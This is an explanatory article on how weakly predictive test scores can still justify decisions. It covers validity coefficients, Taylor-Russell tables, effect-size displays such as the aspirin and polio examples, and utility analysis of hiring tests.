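# When a weakly predictive score justifies action: validity coefficients and decision thresholds

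## What does a validity coefficient measure, and what counts as a weak one?

A validity coefficient measures how closely a score tracks the outcome it is meant to predict. Employers use it to choose hiring tests, and colleges use it to choose entrance exams. Developers of AI models now face the same problem when they try to infer from tests how a model will behave after release. The coefficient is usually low. Psychologists have argued since at least the 1930s over whether a low coefficient is a reason to ignore the score, and the answer also depends on other factors.

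For example, an employer has 1,000 applicants for 200 jobs. Every applicant takes a numerical reasoning test, and the employer plans to hire the 200 with the highest marks. The test has a validity coefficient of .30.

### Score, criterion and correlation

The score here is the applicant's mark, and the criterion is the outcome the score should predict, as actually measured. "Being good at the job" is too vague to use as the criterion, so the employer uses the supervisor's rating after one year. The validity coefficient, written r, is the correlation between the marks and the ratings.

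To compute the coefficient, we subtract the average mark from each person's mark and divide by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. We do the same with the ratings, then multiply each person's two results and average the products. People who are above average on both measures, or below average on both, raise the coefficient, and people who are high on one and low on the other lower it. The coefficient lies between −1 and 1. At 0 there is no straight-line relation, and at 1 the mark predicts the rating exactly.

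The coefficient r is how many standard deviations the predicted job rating rises for each standard deviation increase in test score. If test scores follow a bell curve, an applicant one standard deviation above average scored higher than about 84 percent of the pool. With r = .30, the best forecast of that applicant's job rating is only .30 standard deviations above average, or about the 62nd percentile.

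A scatter plot, with one dot per person, shows how loose the relationship is. Allred, in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, a chapter in a 1991 volume from the US National Research Council, drew such plots for invented groups of 1,000 people with test and performance scores from 0 to 50. At r = .19 the plot is close to a shapeless cloud. People who scored 3 on the test and people who scored 43 both range over the whole performance scale. Even so, if success means a performance score above 25, the success rate rises from 41 percent in the lowest band of test scores to 67 percent in the highest. At r = .52 the cloud tilts obviously but is still wide, and the success rate runs from 14 to 79 percent. At r = .8 the cloud would be much narrower, with the dots spread around the line of best prediction by .6 of a standard deviation, compared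 with .87 at r = .5 and .98 at r = .2. The employer's test, at .30, is closer to the shapeless end, and somebody who looked only at the plot might well conclude that the test was worthless.

Many reports give r squared instead of r. Without the test, the employer's best guess at every applicant's rating is the average rating, and the average squared error of that guess is the variance of the ratings. Using the test to guess reduces this error by a proportion equal to r squared. A test with r = .30 reduces it by 9 percent, and is therefore said to "explain" 9 percent of the variance. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) call this way of speaking actively misleading.

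### From a correlation to a decision

The employer only needs to hire or reject each applicant, which requires a dividing line on both the ratings and the scores. Suppose the employer considers a rating satisfactory if it falls in the upper half of the ratings that all the applicants would earn if hired. Then the base rate, the share of all applicants who would perform satisfactorily, is .50. The selection ratio, the share of applicants the employer hires, is 200 out of 1,000, or .20. The cut score is the lowest score the employer accepts, here the 200th-highest.

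Every applicant now falls into one of four cells. With r = .30 the cells come out roughly as follows.

| | Would do well | Would not do well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 134 (hits) | 66 (false alarms) | 200 |
| Rejected | 366 (misses) | 434 (correct rejections) | 800 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Medical and statistical writers call the same cells true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. An employer normally sees only the top row, because it never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. Allred avoids this problem by assuming a group that an employer tested and then hired regardless of score, which real employers are reluctant to do.

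The figures come from tables that two researchers at the Western Electric Company published before the war. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, worked out what share of the people selected would prove satisfactory for each combination of base rate, selection ratio and r. Their tables also make it plain that r alone does not fix any of the four cells. Here is the same test, still with r = .30, for 1,000 applicants in four situations:

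| Base rate | Selection ratio | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections | Share of hires who do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .20 | 134 | 66 | 366 | 434 | 67% |
| .50 | .05 | 37 | 13 | 463 | 487 | 74% |
| .50 | .50 | 300 | 200 | 200 | 300 | 60% |
| .10 | .20 | 38 | 162 | 62 | 738 | 19% |

In the last row, the employer now counts only the best tenth of the pool as satisfactory. The test is no worse than before, but four out of five hires fall short of this higher standard.

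This is because the base rate and the selection ratio set the table's row and column totals. Given those totals, a single cell determines the other three by subtraction, and r determines that cell.

The terms "hit", "false alarm" and "miss" also apply to actions other than hiring and to bad outcomes. A hit is any case where somebody acted and the outcome occurred or would have occurred. *Psychology 405*, a set of lecture slides (Revelle, 2025), reproduces a 1954 study in which researchers tried to predict which of about 500 military inductees would later receive a psychiatric diagnosis. They flagged 128 men, of whom 49 later received a diagnosis (hits) and 79 did not (false alarms). Another 40 men received a diagnosis but had not been flagged (misses).

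### The normal model

To get from r to that one cell, Taylor and Russell needed an assumption about the shape of the cloud of dots. They assumed that score and criterion both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and that r describes the whole of the link between them. In standard units (distance from the average, in standard deviations) the model amounts to

criterion = r × score + √(1 − r²) × noise,

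where the noise is also bell-shaped, has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the score. With r = .30 the weight on the score is .30 and the weight on the noise is .95.

The outcome counts as having occurred when the criterion is above a cut-off set by the base rate. The cut-off is 0, the average, for a base rate of .50 and 1.28 for a base rate of .10. The selection ratio sets the cut score in the same way, so a ratio of .20 gives a cut score of .84. The hits are the share of people who exceed both the cut-off and the cut score.

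The model also gives a probability for each individual. If Φ(z) stands for the share of a normal distribution that lies below z, then an applicant with score x has a probability of

Φ((r × x − cut-off) / √(1 − r²))

of doing well. For the employer's test with a base rate of .50, an applicant of average score has a 50 percent chance, one who is a standard deviation above average has 62 percent, and one who is two standard deviations above has 74 percent. Later calculations about thresholds for action rest on this formula.

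Software has replaced the printed tables. Waller (2023), in *A Taylor-Russell Function for Multiple Predictors*, describes a program that takes any three of base rate, selection ratio, r and success rate among those selected, and calculates the fourth. A guide to a similar program, *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, works through a case almost identical to the employer's, but with r = .35 instead of .30. The better test would produce 139 hits per 1,000 applicants, turning about five of the employer's false alarms into hits.

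The same guide warns that the model assumes normality, which real data may not have. Allred illustrates the problem with two of the invented groups, which have the same coefficient, .65, but differently shaped scatterplots. In the first group, high scorers all perform well, while low scorers perform at every level. That could happen if the test partly measured prior experience, which some low scorers would later pick up on the job. In the second group, low scorers all perform poorly, while high scorers perform at every level. Two-by-two tables show the same proportion of correct decisions for both groups, but the errors in the first are nearly all misses and the errors in the second are all false alarms. For an employer who most wants to avoid bad hires, the first test is excellent and the second is poor, but r does not distinguish them.

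The size of a coefficient also depends on which kind of correlation a study reports. A correlation between two yes-or-no variables is lower than the underlying correlation between the full scales, because sorting people into two groups discards information. In the normal model, r always means the underlying correlation. Revelle gives the example of a score and a criterion that correlate at .40. If both are split at the average, the yes-or-no correlation is .26. Raising the cut score to two standard deviations above average lowers it to .11, even though the test is the same. The inductees' figures give a yes-or-no correlation of .32, close to the employer's .30, but Revelle estimates the underlying correlation at .53.

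### What people call weak

The best-known labels for the size of a correlation are Jacob Cohen's: about .10 is small, .30 medium and .50 large. Cohen, a statistician, offered them as a convention for use when nothing better was available. According to *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* (Glaser, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the labels have no empirical basis, and typical correlations differ by field, with medians of about .19 in research on individual differences and .24 in social psychology.

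Surveys of published results mostly find that few correlations reach .50, Cohen's threshold for "large". Hemphill (2003) sorted the correlations from 380 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier studies) of psychological tests and treatments. About a third fell below .20, a third between .20 and .30, and a third above .30. In research on ageing, *Effect Size Guidelines, Sample Size Calculations, and Statistical Power in Gerontology* found a median of .20 among 1,108 correlations, with only 6.9 percent reaching .50. When Hemphill asked more than 100 students and psychologists what a large correlation in psychology would be, most named a figure of at least .50 or .60, and such high expectations may cause much of the disappointment with weak scores.

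Predictors of job performance fit the same pattern. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 of them with revised and mostly lower estimates of validity. Structured interviews have the highest validity, at .42, compared with .33 for work samples, .19 for unstructured interviews and .07 for years of experience. Twenty-one of the 25 estimates lie between .10 and .40. If .40 were the minimum for usefulness, almost nothing that employers know about applicants would qualify, although the fact that employers use a predictor doesn't prove that it is useful. Medical tests would not obviously do better, since *Psychological testing and psychological assessment* (2001), a review of more than 125 meta-analyses, found that their validity is comparable to that of psychological tests.

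"Weak or moderate" can therefore describe coefficients of about .1 to .4, as long as readers don't take the words as a judgment of usefulness. The employer's .30 is medium by Cohen's convention and large by Funder and Ozer's. In its testing guide for employers, the U.S. Department of Labor classifies it as "likely to be useful". None of these labels depends on how many jobs there are to fill or what a bad hire costs.

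### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether the employer's test is "valid" may be asking whether it measures numerical reasoning. Psychologists call this construct validity, and the evidence for it concerns how people arrive at their answers. The person may instead be asking whether marks predict ratings, which is what r measures, or whether the employer does better by hiring on the marks than by hiring some other way.

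A yes to one of these does not guarantee a yes to another. The test might measure reading speed instead of numerical reasoning and still predict ratings at .30, because the job involves a lot of reading. It might measure numerical reasoning well and fail to predict ratings, because the job requires none. Taylor and Russell point out that even a perfect predictor is useless to an employer who has to take every applicant.

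Not everyone separates what a test score means from how it is used. Shepard (2016) defends the definition in the American professional standards for testing, under which validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of scores for proposed uses. On that view, interpretation and use are a single idea, so it makes little sense to certify a test before asking what it is for. Other theorists think this confuses the two. Shepard is surely right that nobody should validate a test in the abstract, but the employer still needs different evidence for each question, and a correlation of .30 bears directly only on prediction.

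The Department of Labor's guide shows how easy it is to confuse how well a test predicts with whether to use it. It rightly tells employers to weigh the selection ratio, the cost of a hiring error and the chance of finding a qualified applicant by luck. It then advises that an employer would probably want a test from the top band, above .35, if a worker's mistake could be dangerous. That is good advice if such a test is available. But if the only alternative to a test at .30 is to pick 200 applicants at random, an employer who rejects the test because mistakes are dangerous will hire about 100 unsatisfactory workers instead of 66.

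## Does explaining a tenth of the variance make a score useless?

A test that correlates with job ratings at r = .30 leaves 91 percent of the variance in those ratings unexplained. Critics of weak scores conclude that an employer who hires based on such a test is mostly guessing, and they have a good case for any single applicant.

Before seeing an applicant's mark, the employer can be 95 percent sure only that the applicant's rating will fall between the 2.5th and the 97.5th percentile. A mark one standard deviation above average moves the best forecast up to the 62nd percentile, but the 95 percent range still runs from about the 6th percentile to the 98th. Its width shrinks from 3.92 standard deviations to 3.74, which is less than 5 percent. The applicant could still turn out to be one of the worst workers in the firm or one of the best. Comparing applicants is not much safer. If two are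 picked at random, the one with the higher mark will earn the higher rating about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

An older index puts a number on this vagueness. The psychologist Clark Hull, who published a book on aptitude testing in 1928, measured the efficiency of a test as

E = 1 − √(1 − r²).

The square root is the spread of outcomes around the forecast, as a share of the spread without any forecast, so E is the proportion by which the test reduces the spread. The reduction is 4.6 percent for the employer's test and 13 percent for a test with r = .50. It reaches half only at r = .87. Taylor and Russell observed that tests in employment offices and schools usually had coefficients between .20 and .50, which meant values of E from 2 to 13 percent. They thought the index had made many people needlessly pessimistic about testing.

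They had no quarrel with the arithmetic. Their complaint was that it answers a question the employer has no need to ask.

### What Taylor and Russell asked instead

Their diagram is a scatterplot with a horizontal line for satisfactory performance and a vertical line for the cut score, which divide the dots into the four cells of the employer's table. Without the test, the share of satisfactory workers is the base rate. With it, the employer hires only people to the right of the vertical line, and the share of them who are satisfactory is what matters. Someone far above the horizontal line counts the same as someone just above it, so the employer can badly mispredict a worker's rating and still make a good hire.

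They proposed judging a test by the proportion of people hired who will succeed, given the base rate and the selection ratio, instead of by the efficiency index. That proportion is then compared with what a worthless test and a perfect test would achieve in the same situation.

In their own example, half of a firm's workers are satisfactory, the firm needs only the best 30 percent of its applicants, and its test has r = .50. According to their tables, 74 percent of the people hired would be satisfactory. That figure would be 50 percent with a worthless test and 100 percent with a perfect one, so this test achieves 24 of the 50 possible points of improvement, or nearly half. The efficiency index for the same test is 13 percent.

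The tables cover eleven base rates and eleven selection ratios, with r rising from 0 to 1 in steps of .05. The last three columns below give the share of hires who succeed when the base rate is .50.

| r | r squared | Efficiency index | 10% hired | 30% hired | 90% hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .00 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| .10 | 1% | 0.5% | 57% | 55% | 51% |
| .30 | 9% | 5% | 71% | 64% | 52% |
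| .50 | 25% | 13% | 84% | 74% | 54% |
| .70 | 49% | 29% | 95% | 85% | 55% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 56% |

With r = .30 and one applicant in ten hired, 71 of every 100 hires succeed instead of 50. With nine in ten hired, the success rate is only 52 percent, largely because the firm hires almost everyone. If 500 of 1,000 applicants would do well and the firm hires 900, even a perfect test cannot raise the success rate above 56 percent. In the normal model, the .30 test adds about 21 good hires per 1,000 applicants in both situations, which raises the success rate by 21 percentage points among 100 hires but only about 2 among 900. Taylor and Russell also noticed that using a test with r = .50 to pick the top-scoring 20 percent of applicants gives a higher success rate (78 percent) than using a perfect test to pick the top 65 percent (77 percent).

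Their reply slightly overstates the value of weak tests. By their measure, the .30 test achieves 42 percent of what a perfect test would when the firm hires one in ten. But a perfect test would find the ten best people in every hundred, and the success rate counts them only as satisfactory, though most would be far better than that. If every increment of performance counts, the share equals r, or 30 percent, which is still more than six times the figure from the efficiency index. The tables also assume that applicants resemble the present staff, which will be wrong if the firm already turns away its worst applicants in some other way.

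Taylor and Russell acknowledged in a footnote that others, including Hull himself, had already pointed out the importance of the selection ratio.

### Aspirin, polio and rare outcomes

The best-known defence of small correlations is the psychologist Robert Rosenthal's (1990) example of a trial in which about 22,000 physicians took either aspirin or a placebo. The organisers stopped the trial early because they thought it unethical to keep withholding aspirin from half the participants. Yet the correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack was .034, so aspirin "explained" about a tenth of one percent of the variance (r² = .0011).

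To show what such a correlation amounts to, Rosenthal used a format from an earlier paper with Donald Rubin, *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (1982). The display starts from 50 percent, adds half of r for one group and subtracts half of r for the other. These are the actual rates of heart attack and the rates in the display:

| | Heart attacks | Actual rate | Rate in the display |
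|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 104 of 11,037 | 0.94% | 48.3% |
| Placebo | 189 of 11,034 | 1.71% | 51.7% |

The display is easy to misread because it describes an imaginary group in which half of the people have the outcome, as Randolph and Edmondson (2005) explain in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)*. In the aspirin trial only about one in 75 did. The display therefore overstates the absolute difference in risk, showing 3.4 percentage points when the real difference was 0.8. It also understates the relative reduction, showing about 7 percent when the real reduction was 45 percent. Rosenthal seems to have made the same mistake about another trial, with r = .04, when he wrote as though the treatment had saved 4 patients in every 100.

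Randolph and Edmondson still like the display for lay audiences. One of them used it to present an after-school programme to people who did not understand the effect size, and they understood at once when they saw that about 53 percent of pupils improved. But that figure came from the formula, and the audience may well have thought someone had counted the pupils who improved. An evaluation by Thompson and Schumacker in 1997 found that the display dramatically distorts effects when success rates are far from 50 percent. Rosenthal had conceded by then that a ratio of risks, or the difference between the two rates, is better when an outcome is very rare or very common.

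r can be small even when a treatment has a large effect. In the trial of the Salk polio vaccine, 33 of 200,745 vaccinated children later developed polio, compared with 115 of 201,229 in the control group. Ferguson, in *An Effect Size Primer*, points out that r is .011 here and could not have exceeded .017 even if the vaccine had prevented every case. Nearly all the children in both groups stayed healthy, so there was hardly any variance for a vaccine to explain. The risk ratio is much more informative for a doctor, since it shows that the unvaccinated children were 3.5 times as likely to get polio.

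Scores have the same problem. Suppose that people who will have some outcome score .8 of a standard deviation higher, on average, than people who will not. McGrath and Meyer, in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, calculate that r is .37 if half of all people have the outcome but .11 if only 2 percent do. They do not regard the lower figure as a mistake, because a rare event is harder to predict.

A risk ratio isn't enough on its own either. Ferguson says to read it together with the underlying risk, because doubling a risk of 1 percent may matter little, while doubling one of 10 percent may matter a lot. The vaccine's risk ratio is 3.5 and aspirin's is 1.8, but the vaccine prevented one case for roughly every 2,500 children vaccinated, while aspirin prevented one heart attack for every 130 people who took it. Ferguson also suggests 2.0 as the lowest ratio of practical significance. Aspirin's ratio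 is below that, though Ferguson makes allowances for rigorous trials of outcomes such as death. A doctor needs to know how many heart attacks the pill prevents, how bad they are, what the pill costs, and what side effects it has.

So the aspirin trial shows that an action can be well worth taking even when r squared is tiny, but not that a score with r = .034 would be worth using. The trial's correlation is between an action and its result, aspirin was cheap, and the outcome was rare enough to keep r low.

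### Squared cents and repeated decisions

Funder and Ozer object to squaring the correlation. They borrow the example of a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and wins the value of each coin that lands heads. The total winnings correlate .447 with the result of the nickel and .894 with the result of the dime. The dime's correlation is twice as large, as it should be, because the dime is worth twice as much. After squaring, the nickel explains 20 percent of the variance and the dime 80 percent, as if a dime were worth four nickels. This happens because the Variance is in squared cents, while the winnings are in cents. The squares do add up to 1, and Funder and Ozer accept that r squared may have some use as a measure of how well a model fits its data.

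Their other argument is that small effects add up through repetition. In 1985 the psychologist Robert Abelson calculated that a baseball player's skill explains about a third of one percent of the variance in a single turn at bat (r = .056). But a typical major-league player bats about 550 times in a season. If skill stays constant and each turn is independent, skill correlates with the season's batting average at about .80. A team of players who hit 30 percent of the time will probably reach the playoffs, while a team of players who hit 20 percent of the time may finish last.

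The employer is in a similar position, with 200 hires in place of 550 at-bats. Nobody can say which of the 200 will do well, but the total is much easier to predict. With the test, the employer should expect about 134 good workers, and chance will rarely push the number outside the range from 121 to 147. If it hired at random, it should expect 100, with a range from 86 to 114. The two ranges do not overlap, although the forecast for each person is almost as vague with the test as without it. An employer with one job to fill also raises its chance of a good hire from 50 to 67 percent by hiring from the top fifth, but it cannot count on seeing any benefit.

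Funder and Ozer apply the idea to a single life. They imagine a student whose agreeable personality makes each social encounter very slightly more likely to go well (r = .05, a figure they assume). At 20 encounters a day, they reckon, the student would have as many encounters in under a month as a baseball player has at-bats in a season, and the effect on popularity would be noticeable. They admit that not every small effect builds up, because people get used to things, and bodies and moods tend to return to normal. They also insist that the correlation must first be well established, which takes a large sample when the correlation is small. A study of 400 people cannot quite distinguish r = .10 from zero, and r = .05 takes about 1,500.

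Other psychologists think this argument has become too convenient. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, replied to a different paper that had cited Funder and Ozer in support of small effects. They fear that researchers will use such statements as a "blanket justification" for any effect, however trivial, and they list several papers that they think already do. They argue that anyone who says an effect accumulates should show that it does, or at least give reasons that evidence could refute. Their example is the Implicit Association Test, a reaction-time test of unconscious bias. Its defenders have argued that its small effects add up over time but, according to Primbs and colleagues, have never shown this. In large psychological data sets, almost everything also correlates slightly with everything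 else, in some areas perhaps as strongly as r = .10.

They also reject aspirin as a precedent, using an analogy from Ferguson. A bulletproof vest makes a large difference to people who get shot, but its correlation with survival across the whole population is tiny because hardly anybody gets shot. A trial of a treatment for depression enrols only depressed people, so a small correlation there can't be explained in the same way.

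A rare outcome doesn't explain the employer's low correlation either, since half of its applicants would do well. The .30 test can still be useful because its benefits add up across hires, which requires no psychological theory. Hiring 67 good workers out of 100 is more useful than hiring 50, and no process of habituation cancels the difference. The criticism by Primbs and colleagues applies much more strongly to accounts of effects accumulating in one person over time, such as the agreeable student. For hiring, the employer needs evidence that the correlation is .30 for this job and these applicants.

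### Squaring with a correction

In *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) try to make the percentage of variance look better instead of dropping it. A job rating depends partly on whether the supervisor who gives it is lenient or harsh, and a test that applicants take before they meet their supervisor cannot predict which kind they will get. They estimate from earlier research that only 20 to 30 percent of the variance in ratings comes from the person being rated, so they propose dividing r squared by about .25. A test with r = .20 then explains 16 percent of the variance that any test could explain, instead of 4 percent of the total. By the same measure, four common tools together (an interview, an emotional intelligence measure, a cognitive ability test and a personality questionnaire) explain about 66 percent.

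Oh and Le, in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, agree with Foster and colleagues that tests work better than people think but disagree with nearly everything else. Foster and colleagues' proposal still squares the coefficient, so a test at .40 looks four times as good as a test at .20 when it is twice as good. A test at .60 would explain an impossible 144 percent of the predictable variance. Oh and Le also show that the method is equivalent to applying the textbook correction for unreliable ratings, which divides r by the square root of their reliability, and then squaring the result. With a reliability of .25, a coefficient of .30 becomes .60, whose square is .36, the same result Foster and colleagues get by dividing .09 by .25. Oh and Le don't accept the .25 either, since pooled studies mostly put the reliability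 of one supervisor's ratings at .50 to .60. They would keep using the correlation, corrected but not squared, because an employer's benefit depends on r, not its square.

*Same as it ever was* (Sackett, Putka and Hoffman, 2024) gives a third estimate of the predictable share, about 68 percent. Foster and colleagues had counted only the performance that shows up across every part of the job and every kind of rater. But some people are better at one part of the job than another, or are rated higher by supervisors than by colleagues, and tests can predict some of that too. On this estimate, a test with r = .20 explains 5.9 percent of the predictable variance, and the four tools explain about 24 percent instead of 66.

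The critics have the stronger argument. Dividing by .25 makes the number more encouraging, but the employer would still hire the same 200 people. The reliability of ratings matters for a different reason: if ratings are a noisy record of performance, the employer's test predicts actual performance better than it predicts ratings. With a reliability of .68, the test's coefficient would rise from .30 to about .36, which is believable. With a reliability of .25, it would rise to .60, which is hard to believe of a numerical reasoning test when structured interviews, the best predictor employers have, reach only .42.

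### Where the objection still holds

Some decisions depend on how well a score predicts a single case. Suppose the employer hired only applicants with at least a 95 percent chance of doing well. In the normal model, with a base rate of .50 and r = .30, an applicant would need a score 5.2 standard deviations above average, which fewer than one person in ten million achieves. Even an 80 percent chance requires a score 2.7 standard deviations above average, and only about 4 of the 1,000 applicants would have one. With r = .50, about 70 applicants would have at least an 80 percent chance. For anyone who must be nearly certain about a particular person before acting, the .30 test is close to useless, as its r squared of 9 percent suggests.

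The employer with 200 jobs to fill doesn't need such certainty, because it will hire 200 people whatever it knows about them. A perfect test would give it 100 more good workers than chance would, and the weak test gives it about 34 more, a third of the possible improvement. An employer who assumed that explaining 9 percent of the variance meant achieving 9 percent of that improvement would undervalue the test by a factor of nearly four.

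## How much is gained by acting on a weak score?

Taylor and Russell's success rate counts a barely satisfactory worker the same as an outstanding one. The employer also can't compare it directly with the price of the test. Both problems can be solved by estimating how much more the hires' work is worth than the work of people hired at random.

Richardson (1944), in *The Interpretation of a Test Validity Coefficient in Terms of Increased Efficiency*, came close to measuring this gain by comparing the total effectiveness of a selected group with that of a group picked by chance. But the formula required an estimate of how much more effective selected people were than rejected ones, and employers seldom see the rejected ones at work. In 1949 Hubert Brogden showed how to calculate the gain from r instead, and Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser later added the cost of testing. Psychologists call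 this method utility analysis.

### From r to money

In the normal model, an applicant's criterion in standard units is r times the score, plus noise. Now average this over everyone hired. The employer looked only at scores, and the noise is unrelated to scores, so it averages out to about zero. The hires' average criterion is therefore r times their average score. Multiplying by the value of one standard deviation of performance gives the gain per hire in money, and multiplying by the number of hires gives the total. The employer then subtracts the cost of testing everyone, including the people it rejected:

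gain = n × r × SD × z − N × c

Here n is the number hired, SD is the standard deviation of the yearly value of a worker's performance, z is the average standardised score of those hired, N is the number tested and c is the cost per test. People hired at random would have an average score of zero, so the formula gives the improvement over random hiring.

If scores follow a bell curve and the employer hires from the top down, the average standard score of those hired, z, is the height of the curve at the cut score divided by the selection ratio. When the employer hires the top 10 percent, the height is .1755, so z is 1.755. With r = .30, the average hire performs .53 standard deviations better than the average applicant. When the employer hires the top half, z is .80 and the improvement is only .24 standard deviations.

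Suppose the job pays $50,000 and one standard deviation of performance is worth $20,000 a year, or 40 percent of pay. With 1,000 applicants and r = .30, the gains before testing costs are:

| Number hired | Average score (z) | Gain per hire, in standard deviations | Gain per hire per year | Total gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.755 | .53 | $10,530 | $1.05 million |
| 200 | 1.40 | .42 | $8,400 | $1.68 million |
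| 500 | .80 | .24 | $4,790 | $2.39 million |
| 900 | .195 | .06 | $1,170 | $1.05 million |

The gain per hire falls as the employer hires a larger share of applicants, but the total gain rises until the employer hires half of them. Rejecting only the bottom 100 applicants produces the same total gain as hiring only the top 100.

Since r multiplies everything except the testing cost, the gain before that cost is proportional to r. With 200 jobs to fill, a perfect test would be worth $5.6 million a year, and the .30 test is worth 30 percent of that, or $1.68 million. Oh and Le note that the proportion is exact only if testing is free, but testing at $50 per applicant would cost only $50,000.

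Setting the gain to zero gives the smallest r that pays for the test:

r = (N × c) / (n × SD × z)

For the employer, the break-even r is $50,000 divided by $5.6 million, or about .009, so almost any real correlation would cover the cost. If each applicant instead takes a day-long assessment that costs $1,000, the break-even r rises to .18. At $2,000 it is .36, and using a score with r = .30 would lose money in the first year. But if the hires stay for three years and the score predicts their performance equally well throughout, the break-even r falls to .12.

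### When the formula holds

The formula assumes that value rises roughly linearly with score, so that each extra point on the test adds the same amount on average. If the job needs only moderate numerical skill, very high marks on a numerical test add nothing, and the formula overstates the gain from hiring the top scorers. Cabrera and Raju, in *Utility Analysis*, cite evidence that hiring tests meet this condition. They also point out that researchers usually know how well a test correlates with supervisors' ratings but not with money, and have to assume that the two correlations are equal.

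The formula assumes that the employer hires from the top score down. Otherwise, the calculation must use the actual average score of the people hired. The formula gives only an average gain, so the employer can rely on it only over many hires. With 200 hires, the expected gain is $8,400 per hire, and the actual average will usually fall between about $5,700 and $11,100. A single hire from the top fifth has the same expected gain, but the 95 percent range runs from about $29,000 below the average applicant to $46,000 above.

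Finally, the total value has to be the sum of the values of the individual cases. A fast worker on an assembly line that moves at a fixed speed produces nothing extra. If one disastrous hire could bankrupt a firm, the firm should not simply average that loss with the gains from its other hires.

### The programmer study

Employers hardly used Brogden's formula for thirty years, mainly because they had no practical way to estimate the value of a standard deviation of performance. In *Impact of Valid Selection Procedures on Work-Force Productivity*, Schmidt, Hunter and colleagues (1979) asked supervisors for that estimate so they could work out what the US federal government and the national economy would gain from using the Programmer Aptitude Test to hire computer programmers.

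Each supervisor estimated the yearly dollar value of work by an average programmer, a superior one who outperforms 85 percent of colleagues, and a poor one who outperforms only 15 percent. The researchers suggested considering what an outside firm would charge for the same work. On a bell curve, the 85th percentile is about one standard deviation above the average and the 15th is about one below, so the average of the two gaps in dollar value is an estimate of the standard deviation.

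According to Hunter (1984), a study showed that the federal government could save $376 million over ten years by using a cognitive test to select half of its applicants instead of selecting at random. The study revived interest in the formula behind this estimate, and critics soon challenged each of the formula's inputs.

### Are the sums believable?

The value of a standard deviation is the easiest input to criticize, because doubling it doubles the gain. Supervisors often give very different figures for the same percentile, and Cabrera and Raju describe a study in which some could not or would not distinguish an average worker from one at the 85th percentile. Supervisors' figures also tend to be high. *Continuous and monetary utility*, a guide to the personnelSelectionUtility software package, reports that the percentile method gives values about 1.8 times as large as methods based on pay.

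Defenders of the formula responded by collecting measurements of output. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) found that the standard deviation of workers' output was about 19 percent of the average in simple jobs, 32 percent in moderately complex jobs and 48 percent in highly complex jobs, with still larger differences in sales. Workers clearly differ in output, but a percentage of output does not translate directly into a percentage of pay.

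In some jobs the usual estimates may be too low. Joo, Aguinis and colleagues (2022), in *HRM's financial value from obtaining more star performers*, analysed the output of 824,924 workers in 206 samples, in fields from banking to sport. A few stars often produced far more than a bell curve would predict, and calculations that used the actual distributions gave gains up to nine times as large as those from standard methods. These gains include all the value that stars create, but an employer may have to pay much of it to them in salary.

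Boudreau (1990) argues in *"Cost-Benefit" Analysis Applied to Personnel/Human Resource Management Decisions* that imprecision matters only if it could change the decision, which is a better answer to the charge of guessing. The employer's $50 test pays for itself within a year if a standard deviation of performance is worth more than about $600. Whether the true figure is $8,000 or $20,000 therefore doesn't affect the decision to use the test, though it matters a great deal to anyone who presents the gain as a forecast.

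Another criticism is that the best applicants often turn jobs down. Suppose half of those offered a job refuse, so the employer must make offers to the top 400 applicants to fill 200 jobs. If refusals are unrelated to scores, z falls from 1.40 to .97 and the yearly gain falls from $1.68 million to $1.16 million. If the 200 top scorers all refuse, z is .53 and the gain is about $640,000. The formula still works if z is the average score of the people who start, but an employer deciding whether to buy the test has to guess how many will refuse.

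The comparison with random hiring is harder to defend, because hardly any employer hires at random. According to figures cited in personnelSelectionUtility, 97 percent of organisations check references and 81 percent hold unstructured interviews. Replacing r with the difference between the new procedure's validity and the old one's corrects for this. In the guide's example of 100 hires over three years, a procedure with r = .35 is worth $7.3 million more than random hiring but $3.1 million more than a procedure with r = .20.

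The same correction shrinks the employer's gain. If the employer already uses unstructured interviews, with a validity of .19, replacing them with the test would add .11, worth about $620,000 a year instead of $1.68 million. Keeping the interviews and adding the test would be better, but the combined validity would be less than the sum of the two, .49. Even if interview and test scores are unrelated, their best combination has a validity of about .36, so the test adds about $920,000. Sturman (2001), in *Utility Analysis for Multiple Selection Devices and Multiple Outcomes*, likewise found that estimates fall sharply when the calculation includes several selection tools and several aspects of performance.

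John Hunter, one of the researchers behind the programmer study, estimated that employers who hired through the US Employment Service could gain almost $80 billion a year from ability testing. A National Research Council committee reviewed his calculation in *Evaluation of Economic Claims* (National Academies Press). Hunter had assumed a validity of .5, a standard deviation of 40 percent of wages and one hire for every ten applicants, which gives a gain of 35 percent of wages. The committee thought .2, 20 percent and one in six were more realistic, which gives 5.6 percent. After further corrections, it put the total at between $1.5 billion and $10 billion.

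Hunter had justified the comparison with random hiring by claiming that the Service's existing methods were no better than chance. The committee found no convincing evidence for this claim and noticed that it contradicted another part of Hunter's analysis, which adjusted the test's validity upwards on the grounds that people already in jobs are a selected group. They would not be a selected group if employers had picked them at random.

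The committee's most important objection was that nobody can add up such gains across a whole economy. When one firm hires the best applicants, other firms have to hire from the rest. The country benefits only if testing moves people into jobs where their abilities make more difference. The objection does not weaken the case for testing by a single employer, which can leave the low scorers to other employers.

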